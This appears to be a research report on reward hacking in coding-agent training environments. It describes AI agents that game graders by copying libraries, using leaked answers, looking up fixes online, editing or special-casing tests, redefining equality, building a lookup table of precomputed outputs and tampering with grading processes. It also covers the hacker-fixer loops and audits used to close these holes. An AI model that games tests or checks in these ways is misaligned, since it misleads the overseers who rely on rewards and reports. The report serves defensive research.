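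The grader can inspect a program before running it when the designer cares how the program works as well as what it outputs. Agents in Avalon-M1's build-from-scratch tasks often used existing software to do the work. One copied a Markdown library into its own source code under a new name, and another wrote a version of Git that passed difficult merges to an existing tool. Zarov and colleagues fixed such problems in 15 environments. Their Rust builds now reject any library outside a fixed list, code that escapes the language's safety checks, and finished programs that contain functions for launching other programs.

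### Leaked answers

An agent that has seen a leaked answer can submit the correct patch and receive a reward of 1 without tampering with the tests or the grader. This can happen even when every protection described so far is working, so designers have to check for leaks separately.

The most widespread problem that Zarov and colleagues found was that environments returned the reference answer to the model, which 60 of their 147 did in some form. Mostly the environment itself passed the answer on through feedback text, metadata attached to a tool's result, or error messages meant to let the agent try again. SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of coding tasks, listed every hidden test by name after a failed submission, along with whether it had passed. Test names often describe the behaviour they check, so such a list can serve as a second, more detailed task description.

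The environments now report only whether the submission was correct, its score and some counts. Even a count leaks information if the agent can submit repeatedly, because it can vary one thing at a time and see how the count changes. Zarov and colleagues also changed their software so that an environment does not grade repeat submissions again, and 48 environments adopted the changed version.

Version history leaks answers in more ways than the leftover commits described earlier. Zarov and colleagues found that SWE-smith, another task collection, introduced each bug as an uncommitted change to a working repository. Comparing the files with the last commit showed exactly where the bug was, and one routine command removed the bug. Agents have also gone online to look up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. The American standards agency NIST read transcripts of several models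 on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that OpenAI's o3 had done this in two cases and the other models in none. That rate is low, but these were evaluation runs, and in training each success would have made the next lookup more likely.

### Rewards for no work

A grader that the agent cannot reach, and that leaks nothing, can still give high rewards to worthless submissions. The most striking example in Avalon-M1 is a task to write a C compiler. The sandbox deliberately included a set of public test programs, along with gcc, which the task needed for the final steps of a build. The designers expected that an agent might store the right output for each public program, so they graded submissions again on copies with different variable names and spacing.

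One agent used gcc to compute the outputs for the whole public set and stored them in a lookup table. The table identified each program by a fingerprint that ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered copies. The submission scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. Zarov and colleagues then made deeper alterations, such as writing constants in another form and adding redundant parentheses, and the table failed on 98.6 percent of the programs. They regard this as a partial fix. A future agent might build a table that ignores those differences too, but no table can contain programs that the environment generates afresh for each build.

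Other graders gave high scores to agents that returned the same answer every time. In one environment, agents wrote a graphics driver, part of whose job is to compile small programs called shaders. In 93 percent of the visible compilation tests, the shader was supposed to fail to compile, so a driver that rejected every shader earned most of the available credit. Rejecting every shader accounted for about 80 percent of each of the three best scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. Zarov and colleagues fixed graders that rewarded constant answers in 16 environments.

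Most of the fixes use chance-corrected credit, which subtracts what an agent could earn without doing the task. When a program has to tell valid inputs from invalid ones, a suitable measure is Youden's J. Let a be the share of valid inputs that the program accepts and r the share of invalid inputs that it rejects. Then

J = a + r − 1.

A perfect program has a = r = 1 and scores 1. A program that rejects everything has a = 0 and r = 1, so it scores 0 no matter how many of the inputs are invalid. A program that accepts everything also scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0 on average.

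An environment for testing cryptographic software multiplied the two shares instead. This gives a coin flip a quarter of the credit (0.5 × 0.5), though it looks safe because the product a × r is also 0 for any constant answer. In a simulation, a guesser that flipped a coin for each input scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation. Zarov and colleagues recommend testing each grader on submissions that do nothing useful (always pass, always fail, empty output) and requiring that they all score about zero. Such a test takes little effort and would have exposed the graphics driver problem before training started.

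### What does hiding the tests cost?

Hiding the tests is the protection in this section most likely to hamper honest work, because programmers normally read them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how changing an agent's access to the tests affects cheating and honest performance.

ImpossibleBench alters the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repository tasks, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming puzzles, so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, an extra test contradicts an existing one. No correct solution can pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. Each version has 349 repository tasks and 103 puzzles. By default, agents could read and edit the tests and make up to ten submissions, with feedback on failures. They were instructed not to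 modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found one that was wrong.

With full access, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off repository tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles. Zhong and colleagues then repeated the repository tasks with less access.

| Access to the tests | Cheating on repository tasks | Honest work on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% (conflicting version) | The comparison level |
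| Read only | Editing tests no longer works; other methods still do | About as good as with full access |
| Hidden | Near zero | Worse |

"Read only" here means that the grader restored the original tests before scoring, so editing them earned no reward. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, because Claude models did more than 79 percent of their cheating on the conflicting tasks by changing the tests. It helped less with GPT-5 and o3, which used a wider range of methods. They wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often a function had run, or redefined equality so that a value counted as equal to anything.

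The rate for hidden tests is near zero because an agent that cannot see the altered test cannot learn which wrong answer it requires. Most of the remaining passes seem to come from code written to be general enough to handle unexpected tests. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the models would cheat given the chance, but removing the opportunity is enough to meet the payoff condition.

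Other changes left the tests visible and still had large effects on cheating. On the conflicting puzzles, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. Letting agents stop and flag a task for human attention cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting repository tasks from 54 to 9 percent, but reduced Opus 4.1's rate much less. These measures depend on the model complying, and training could make it less likely to comply wherever cheating still raises reward.

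Zhong and colleagues found that cheating was more common on tasks whose original versions were easy, while Gui found that models rarely looked for the answer on easier problems. The two results may be compatible, because Gui counted searches and Zhong and colleagues counted only successful cheats. A model needs some understanding of the code to make a large repository pass a contradictory test.

Some of the benchmark's altered tests are flawed. According to *ImpossibleBench*, a language model wrote them, and the puzzles had no standard solutions to check them against. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting repository tasks because the alteration had broken the test file. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but errors on this scale would not account for rates around 50 percent.

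Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks. On the impossible puzzles, Ghosh measured cheating rates of 21.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8 percent for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 percent for Haiku 5.5. His agents could edit the tests, but none of the successful cheats left an edited test behind. Each was code written to satisfy the incorrect test, so read-only tests would have prevented none of them.

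Tests hidden from the agent do work against such code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that hidden tests added little to what a language-model judge could already detect. In training, however, a cheat that fails the hidden tests earns no reward, whether or not anyone notices it. A designer can therefore give the agent a few example tests to work with and score it on hidden ones.

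Hiding the tests can make an agent fail even after it repairs the bug, because tests often require a particular function name or output format that the task description omits. These failures lower the expected reward for honest work, which makes exploiting any remaining leak more rewarding by comparison. Stating the required names and formats in the description prevents many of these failures without revealing what the tests check.

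## How are exploitable paths found, and what does closing them cost?

Designers can close only the holes they know about, and many environments contain holes that nobody has noticed. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for such holes in 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task's tests without doing the task, and gave them no access to the tests. A language-model judge classified 3,632 of the 4,848 passing rollouts as hacks rather than honest solutions. These hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16 percent of the total. The researchers checked 49 of those tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

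The 16 percent is a lower bound on the share of tasks with holes, because the three models may have missed some. It doesn't estimate how often an agent would cheat unprompted, because the models were told to cheat. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) released the hacks as a public dataset, which at first listed 331 environments.

Many of these tasks have several holes. In one, the agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process with the expected name, or by replacing the tool that reports the resolutions. Closing one hole leaves the other two. In another task, the agent must write a script that diagnoses failing disks from raw data. One agent's script took the diagnosis from the names of the test files, which contained words like "healthy" and "failing",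 instead of from the data.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for weak tests by asking a model to write incorrect patches that would still pass. The model succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Such a patch earns the same reward as a bypass, though it isn't one. The model succeeded on 9 of the 14 SWE-bench tasks in the first round of attempts. The other five took further rounds, in which the model could see why its earlier patches had failed, so any estimate of how common weak tests are depends on how persistently someone searches.

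### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues automated both finding and closing exploitable paths. Their loop uses three language-model agents, each in its own container. A solver first attempts the unmodified task up to four times, and the loop drops the task if every attempt fails. Each round then has three steps.

1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and before each retry it can read a summary of what went wrong.
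2. The fixer studies the successful hack and edits the tests or the container to block it. It can also rule that the hacker solved the task honestly, in which case nothing changes.
3. The solver attempts the patched task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what happened.

The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails all three attempts in a round. Repeating the search after every patch makes the hacker look for the holes that remain.

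Two additions widen the search. The first, verifier access, lets the hacker read the grader's code, which an agent in training could not do. In KernelBench, for example, agents write fast programs, called kernels, for graphics processors, and the score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. A hacker with access to the code raised this ratio by slowing the reference down, and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862. None of 49 attempts without access found that approach. The loop withdraws access after eight rounds so that the final rounds test the grader against a hacker that, like an agent in training, cannot read the code.

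The second addition is a shared defence pool, a repository where fixers for different tasks exchange patches. Fixers may contribute only general repairs to the parts of the grader that the tasks share. On KernelBench, the pool collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final grader for the task that Zhong and colleagues used in their evaluation contained changes from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer. They estimate that model calls for all their experiments cost about 5,000 dollars.

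### Why KernelBench closed and Terminal Bench did not

Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer. They then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the hardened graders without access to the graders' code. For some attacks, they gave it a hint describing a published exploit.

| Share that passed the grader | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
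|---|---|---|
| Attacks without a hint | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Attacks with a hint | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Honest attempts | 98% → 98%, after a further repair | 76% → 65% |

The attack success rate of Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from a different company, also fell on KernelBench without hints, from 61 percent to 0. The Terminal Bench figures include some attackers that ignored their instructions and solved the task. Counting only hacks that a judge confirmed, the rate there without hints fell from 32 to 13 percent.

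The difference arises mainly because every KernelBench task in the experiment used the same grader, which compiles the program, compares its output with the reference and measures its running time. A repair found on one task therefore works on all of them, and the evaluation needed only one task. The 77 Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests and share little beyond the code that launches them. Bercovich and colleagues likewise note that task-specific exploits are harder to patch than exploits of shared software.

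Terminal Bench also runs its tests in the agent's own container, by default with the agent's permissions. The attacks described in all eight hints exploited this by interfering with software that the grader depends on. The most successful attack left a background process running to tamper with the grading, and worked in 87 percent of attempts before hardening and 73 percent after. Patching the tests does little to stop this kind of attack, but grading a copy of the work in a fresh container would prevent it.

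Some tasks have no adequate test. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The designer would have to change the infrastructure or drop the task.

Patches can also create new vulnerabilities. In one variant of the Terminal Bench experiment, the fixers shared patches but the hacker could not read the graders. The rate of confirmed hacks by attackers with hints rose from 43 to 51 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never tried the kind of attack described in the hints, so the patches failed to block that attack and added scripts that it could exploit.

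### Searching before training and auditing during it

*MiMo-V2.6* describes a "hack agent" that attacked coding environments before training. Xiaomi's researchers gave it examples of exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from cached files. It found many more that they had not seen in training and had missed in their clean-up. They closed those holes and ran the agent again, repeating the process as it exposed others, until it could not find a working exploit in any environment.

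In a separate check, a coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent judged every patch against the task description. The tests might be too weak if they passed a patch the auditor judged wrong, or too strict if they failed one it judged right.

Audits continued during training because the changing policy might find shortcuts that the hack agent had missed. For many coding tasks, a language-model grader also compared rollouts on the same task. If it confirmed that a rollout had relied on a leaked answer, it set that rollout's reward to 0 before the update. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout, but each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so 2 percent of a full batch would be about 500. This rate excludes any hacks that the grader failed to recognise.

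Zarov and colleagues relied more heavily on audits during the run. They audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days, using four kinds of check.

- They looked for events that should never happen, such as a session with two final results or a reward that was not a finite number.
- They measured how many sessions each environment lost to crashes and other faults.
- They searched commands and outputs for signs of known hacks, such as reading the grader's files or downloading from a code-hosting site.
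- They looked for clusters of identical scores, and reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what they did.

Checking the scores can expose a hack that nobody anticipated. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with a score of exactly 28.74. An interpreter that prints "error" for every input gets that same score, which was 75 percent of the best legitimate score.

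During the training run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. These included fixes for crashes, faulty grading and exploitable paths. The team had audited the environments before training, but first discovered many kinds of problem in rollouts.

The audits also revealed displacement, in which agents move to another loophole after one is closed. In the OpenSWE case, after the answer was removed from the history, 24 of the 66 sessions downloaded the published fix. Those 24 earned about 87 percent of all the reward, so training on that collection still mostly rewarded copying. On SWE-rebench V2, downloads accounted for 11 of 19 perfect scores. Without a count from before the clean-up, it is hard to tell how many agents switched methods and how many would have gone online anyway.

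Searching for exploits before training lets the operator close a hole before any update has rewarded its use, and the hacker doing the search can have advantages that the policy lacks. An audit during training covers what the current policy does, but an exploit may have been earning reward for days by the time the audit finds it, and closing the hole does not reverse the updates already made. The operator therefore has good reason to do both.

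Audits also depend on somebody recognising a hack because, as Moya and colleagues proved, nobody can tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well a language-model judge could detect hacks from transcripts. The judge rated a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest rollout 97 percent of the time, but only 92 percent of the time when they removed the agent's reasoning. Detection remained good, but an audit of many thousands of rollouts would produce noticeably more errors.

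### When the repairs reject honest work

Hardening Terminal Bench cut the pass rate of honest attempts from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression program, and hackers had passed by faking the signal that the calculation had finished. The fixer added a test that compared intermediate values with those of a reference solution. This blocked the hack but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula. The solver had approved every patch, but its approval shows only that at least one honest solution still passes.

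The damage was much worse on KernelBench, where the final grader rejected every honest submission from both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference program in place of a language-model solver. The reference never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels, so nothing stopped the fixers from blocking that function, even though the task instructions recommended it. One fixer corrected the problem in round 11, but the faulty defence was copied back in from the shared pool in later rounds.

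One more call to Gemini 3 Flash, with an example of a rejected honest program, relaxed the two defences responsible. The final grader then accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest submissions and 92 percent of Opus's, and still blocked every attack. Before relaxation, the grader from round 5 blocked every attack Gemini made without hints, but it also rejected all honest work. After relaxation, it accepted 98 percent of the honest work and 61 percent of the attacks. It had blocked the attacks by rejecting almost everything, so a drop in successful attacks means little without the acceptance rate for honest work.

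Rajan found a similar problem in tests that a language model had written to strengthen weak suites. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the known correct solution. One, for example, expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them. A language-model judge had read the tests and rated 10 of 11 tasks as repaired. Removing the tests that failed on the correct solution left only 3 of those tasks repaired, although the number rose to 9 after the model tried again. Running each new test on the correct solution takes little effort and is evidently worthwhile. But this check has the same limitation as KernelBench's reference program, because a test can accept the one known solution and still reject other correct ones.

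A false zero, meaning a reward of 0 for correct work, can train the agent away from a method that works. Many training methods run several rollouts on the same task and compare each reward with the group's average. The difference is the rollout's advantage. Suppose 4 of 8 rollouts fix a bug, two by a common method and two by an unusual one. With accurate tests, the average reward is 0.5, so the four correct rollouts each have an advantage of +0.5 and the four wrong ones −0.5. If the tests reject the unusual method, the average falls to 0.25. Rollouts using the common method then have an advantage of +0.75, while those using the unusual one have −0.25, the same as the wrong answers, so training discourages the unusual method. If the tests reject all four correct rollouts, every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

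Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, distinguish errors of this kind from random ones. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If both kinds of error strike at random, then on average the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which is the same Youden's J that Zarov and colleagues used for scoring. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment on code generation with J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for accurate grading. Over-strict tests are a different matter, because they reject particular kinds of solution and the agent can learn to avoid those. In another study in the survey, a model trained with a checker that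 wrongly rejected some correct answers ended at 51.82, against 54.46 when the researchers repaired the rejections.

Whether hardening is worthwhile depends partly on how often agents attempt a bypass. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts on Terminal Bench were attacks, the changes that Zhong and colleagues measured imply that hardening would prevent about 11 successful attacks and cause about 104 false zeros. On those figures alone, hardening does not look worthwhile, but attacks that earn reward become more common as training continues, whereas false zeros need not increase in the same way. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. This favours closing the exploitable path, provided someone then checks for honest work that the fix rejects.

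One way to recover that work is to check rejected answers again. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes keeping a fast rule-based checker for mathematics and sending the answers it rejects to a small language model. This reduces false zeros, but the second checker becomes part of the trusted base, and an agent that can get it to accept wrong answers has a new exploit. Zarov and colleagues, who had to correct blocked honest builds or hidden results in 23 environments, recommend treating most runtime alarms as information for auditors. Repeating each check instead of storing its result also prevents one false alarm from invalidating a whole session.

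### What a failed search leaves open

In the hacker-fixer loop, a task counts as robust once the hacker fails three times in a row. A hacker that succeeds in one attempt out of five would still fail three straight attempts about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). More attempts would help, but training involves far more attempts than any search. A search of 50 attempts would probably miss an exploit that works in one rollout in 1,000, yet the exploit would succeed about 25 times in a single training step of 25,000 rollouts.

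On KernelBench, when the hacker could not read the grader and the fixers could not share patches, the loop wrongly classified the task as robust after two rounds. Opus 4.7 then broke the grader in 61 percent of attempts, the same rate as with no defences. The best version of the loop stopped all 49 of Opus's attacks without hints, but 49 failures are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 percent. Those attackers also received no feedback from the grader. During training, every reward changes the agent's policy, so the agent may find exploits that a single blind attempt would miss.

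A search that finds no exploit is therefore more informative when the attacker is a more capable model or has access to the grader. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same model generation as the trained agent is unlikely to miss what the agent would find, because the two would try similar exploits. This is plausible at the start of a run, but less so after the agent has had thousands of rewarded attempts in the environment.

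Independent searches help because searchers have different blind spots. People supplied the eight hints for Terminal Bench, and agents had not been using those exploits on their own. The exploits still worked in 39 percent of attempts after the loop had finished. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and Mang, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that starts from eight patterns of flaw seen in past incidents. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on most of them without solving a task. Repeated repair reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent on four benchmarks, and to zero on two of those. Community review has also led to revisions of 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench.

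A designer can also plant holes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds hidden solutions and readable tests to existing tasks so that researchers can reliably measure whether an agent uses them. The same approach could test a search for holes by counting how many of the planted ones it finds. As the paper acknowledges, though, the benchmark detects only planted holes, and a search that finds all of those may still miss an unfamiliar one.

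The best protection against undiscovered holes is to enforce the property that the task is meant to guarantee instead of blocking the latest exploit. Zarov and colleagues drew this lesson from displacement. In one task that Zhong and colleagues examined, the agent had to rewrite scripts for bash, a common command interpreter, to run under a simpler one called dash. One agent only added a line that passed the scripts back to bash. A fixer could search submissions for that line, but the next agent would write it differently. Running the scripts in a container without bash would defeat every version of the trick, including untried ones.

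## What does training do with a bypass attempt that earns nothing?

Agents still try bypasses in a well-hardened environment. For example, a coding agent may try to download the corrected release, get an error, and go back to fixing the bug. The reward depends only on the fix, but training affects every action in the rollout, including the failed download. It makes them all more likely if the rollout scored better than others on the same task, and less likely if it scored worse.

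### How a reward changes the policy

A language model writes its commands as a series of tokens, or word fragments. For each possible next token it computes a score, called a logit, and it converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Policy-gradient methods train the model by adjusting the parameters that produce these logits. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the standard formula for the direction of the adjustment. For a rollout with a single reward R at the end and no discount for delay, it becomes

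∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) × R ].

As before, J is the expected reward and hₜ is the history of the rollout, here up to step t. E is an average over rollouts, and aₜ is the agent's action at step t. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable, and R sets how far to move them.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this formula would reinforce successes and ignore failures. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses both. According to *OR Else* (2026), the method first appeared in DeepSeekMath and was later the basis for training DeepSeek-R1 at larger scale. GRPO replaces R with the rollout's advantage, which it also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

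Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where R̄ is the group's mean reward and σ the standard deviation. If a share p of the rollouts succeed, then R̄ = p and σ = √(p(1 − p)). A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

*ReMaRL* (2026) notes in its summary of GRPO that all actions in a rollout share the same advantage. If a rollout of 60 commands includes one denied download and ends with a repaired bug, the download receives the same positive advantage as the edit that fixed the bug. Other methods train a second network to estimate the value of each intermediate situation, which can separate useful steps from useless ones. GRPO saves computation by omitting that network and assigns one advantage to the whole rollout.

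### Costless, wasteful and hopeless attempts

The arithmetic is simplest if the groups are large enough for measured success rates to match the true ones, the training objective contains only the advantage term, and rollouts with a bypass attempt are otherwise like the rest.

Suppose the agent tries the download, sees the error, and then fixes the bug as often as it would have without the attempt. If half of all rollouts succeed, with or without an attempt, the expected advantage of an attempt is (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0. Training then doesn't steadily raise or lower the attempt rate, but the rate still changes by chance. If two rollouts in a group of eight try the download, there is a one-in-four chance that both succeed, in which case training usually reinforces the attempt. There is the same chance that both fail, in which case training usually discourages it. Over many updates, the attempt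 rate can drift far up or down, much as the frequency of a gene with no effect on survival can in a small population.

More often, an attempt probably uses up time or space that the honest repair needed. Say 25 percent of rollouts try the download and succeed 40 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 50 percent of the time. The mean reward is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.475, and σ is about 0.499. The expected advantages are

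- with an attempt: (0.4 − 0.475) / 0.499 ≈ −0.15
- without an attempt: (0.5 − 0.475) / 0.499 ≈ +0.05

Training therefore discourages the attempt, although nobody has penalised it. If x is the probability of trying, the expected push on the logit for trying is x(1 − x) times the difference between the two advantages. That difference stays at about −0.2, so the push weakens as attempts become rarer, and is about 19 times weaker at an attempt rate of 1 percent than at 25 percent. Wasted time can make attempts uncommon, but it eliminates them only slowly.

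When a task is too hard for the agent, every rollout fails, so every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. Training then does not correct the bypass attempts, however many there were and however much time they wasted. Gui's models mostly looked for the answer when they were stuck on hard problems, so training is least likely to correct the attempts on the tasks where they are most common. The attempts also have no effect on the update when the task is easy and the agent tries the download in all eight rollouts but fixes the bug in all eight.

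If the attempt had worked on the hard task, its rollouts would have been the only ones with a positive advantage.

### Rare successes and the standard deviation

Environment builders told Barber and Denain that they wanted tasks with perhaps one success in 64 rollouts, which fall between the hopeless task and the ordinary one. The lone success has an advantage of about +7.9, and each of the 63 failures has about −0.13. Suppose 16 of the 64 rollouts tried a download that had no effect on the outcome. Three times out of four, the success is among the other 48 rollouts, and the 16 advantages add up to about −2. Otherwise, they add up to about +6. The probability-weighted average of these totals is still 0, but a single lucky rollout can strongly reinforce a useless attempt.

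Much of that strength comes from dividing by σ, which is small when nearly all rollouts agree. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduced a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that uses only the reward minus the mean. The effect is visible in a group of eight:

| Rollouts that succeed | Advantages with the division (success, failure) | Advantages without it (success, failure) |
|---|---|---|
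| 4 of 8 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.88, −0.13 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.13, −0.88 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the division never changes the sign of an advantage. A costless attempt still has an expected advantage of 0, the wasteful attempt goes from −0.15 to −0.075, and the hopeless task still produces no update. But lopsided groups get less weight. With the division, a lone success in 64 counts about eight times as much as a success in an evenly split group, compared with about twice as much without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls the extra weight from the division a difficulty bias, because tasks where almost all attempts succeed or almost all fail get the largest advantages. In experiments, *Part I* (2025) found that removing the division made training more stable when rewards were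 highly concentrated but made little difference when they varied more.

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, σ, the standard deviation of rewards within a group of rollouts, determines the size of the update. GRPO divides by σ, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where σ is 0. None of the three can correct a bypass attempt when every rollout fails the task.

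Dr. GRPO also removes a second adjustment, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that incorrect answers became much shorter without the two adjustments. With the length adjustment, an agent that fails after a long series of bypass attempts has written more tokens than one that simply fails, so each token in its rollout, including those in the attempts, is discouraged less.

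Groups in real training are also smaller than assumed. On a task that the agent solves 2 percent of the time, a group of eight produces an update only if at least one rollout succeeds. The group's measured success rate is then at least 12.5 percent, so the success looks less exceptional than it was. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by σ rescales this kind of bias but does not remove it.

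Some training objectives also penalize moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model from before training. *ReMaRL* defines this penalty as β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty acts even when every advantage is 0, and it pulls the attempt rate towards the reference model's. This limits random drift, but it can also keep training from eliminating a bad habit that the reference model already had. In the wasteful case, suppose the reference model tries the download 25 percent of the time, β is 0.1 and training doesn't divide by σ. If the penalty applies to the choice of whether to try, the attempt rate settles at about 11 percent instead of continuing to fall.

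### Credit by correlation

Because the whole rollout shares one advantage, a useless attempt gets credit if it tends to occur in rollouts that succeed for another reason. Suppose half of an agent's rollouts begin with a wide search of the file system. These rollouts succeed 60 percent of the time because the search finds documentation, while the rest succeed 40 percent of the time. In 40 percent of the wide searches, or 20 percent of all rollouts, the agent also tries to open a locked directory that might contain the tests, and the sandbox blocks it. These attempts have an expected advantage of (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +0.2, although they contributed nothing to the success.

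On average, this credit does not affect the choice to try the lock, because wide searches that include an attempt succeed as often as those that don't and so get equal credit. But training reinforces the wide search, which makes attempts more common too. If the share of rollouts that begin with a wide search rises from 50 to 90 percent, the attempt rate rises from 20 to 36 percent. The attempt rate could rise further if the model does not represent "search widely" and "try the lock" as separate habits, since reinforcing one would then strengthen the other.

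Rollouts with bypass attempts can score poorly even when training isn't removing the attempts, because the agent may try a bypass mostly when it is already stuck. Suppose half of the rollouts get stuck and succeed 20 percent of the time, the other half succeed 80 percent of the time, and the agent tries a bypass only when stuck. Attempts then have an expected advantage of (0.2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.6, but so do the stuck rollouts in which the agent kept working honestly. Training therefore favours neither option, and the attempt rate falls only if the agent learns to get stuck less often.

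Sometimes a bypass attempt helps the agent do the task legitimately. A search for the hidden tests may reveal how the project builds its code, or a refusal message may include a package source that the agent is allowed to use. Training then reinforces the attempt because it helped earn the reward, so the environment fails the payoff condition even though the agent goes on to fix the bug properly. A designer can prevent this by giving every agent this information at the start.

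The arithmetic shows that credit by correlation can happen, but how large it is when training real language-model agents is an open question. The closest precedent is research on shields, programs that stop a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The designer must then decide what reward to record for the agent's original choice. If that choice gets the safe replacement's reward, the best policy the agent can find is likely to include unsafe choices. A denied download followed by a successful repair is similar, because the download attempt gets credit for what the agent did next.

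### Removing an action or letting it fail

Games offer a cleaner comparison because a program can list every legal move. Designers can remove illegal moves from the agent's options (action masking) or let the agent try them and fail, with or without a penalty.

Masking replaces the move's logit with a very large negative number, so its probability becomes practically 0. Huang and Ontañón illustrate the effect with four equally likely actions and a reward of 1. If the agent picks the first, the update to the four logits is in proportion to

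[0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25].

With the third action masked, it becomes

[0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33].

Training does not change the masked action's logit. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training therefore pushes down legal actions that turn out badly more than illegal ones. The agent never learns that the illegal action is useless, because it never tries it.

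When a sandbox blocks a bypass, the model still writes the command, the command fails, and the command's tokens stay in the rollout and receive its advantage. This is like letting a player make an illegal move that has no effect and earns 0, whereas masking would prevent the player from choosing the move. The closest equivalent to masking would be to restrict which tokens the model can produce, which is hard when an agent can write arbitrary programs and reach the same file in many ways.

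Huang and Ontañón compared these treatments in a simple strategy game, where a worker earned rewards for harvesting resources and bringing them home. A total reward of 40 counted as solving the task, and a game lasted at most 200 actions. They trained each agent four times and averaged the results. The invalid commands in the table are those addressed to a unit the agent could not select.

| Treatment of invalid commands | Smallest map: reward, invalid commands per game | Largest map: reward, invalid commands per game |
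|---|---|---|
| No effect, no penalty | 30.3, 2 | 0.5, 198 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40, almost none | 0.5, none |
| Penalty of 1 | 0, none | 0, 50 |
| Masked | 40, not applicable | 40, not applicable |
| Masked in training, mask then removed | 33.5, 64 | 17.4, 150 |

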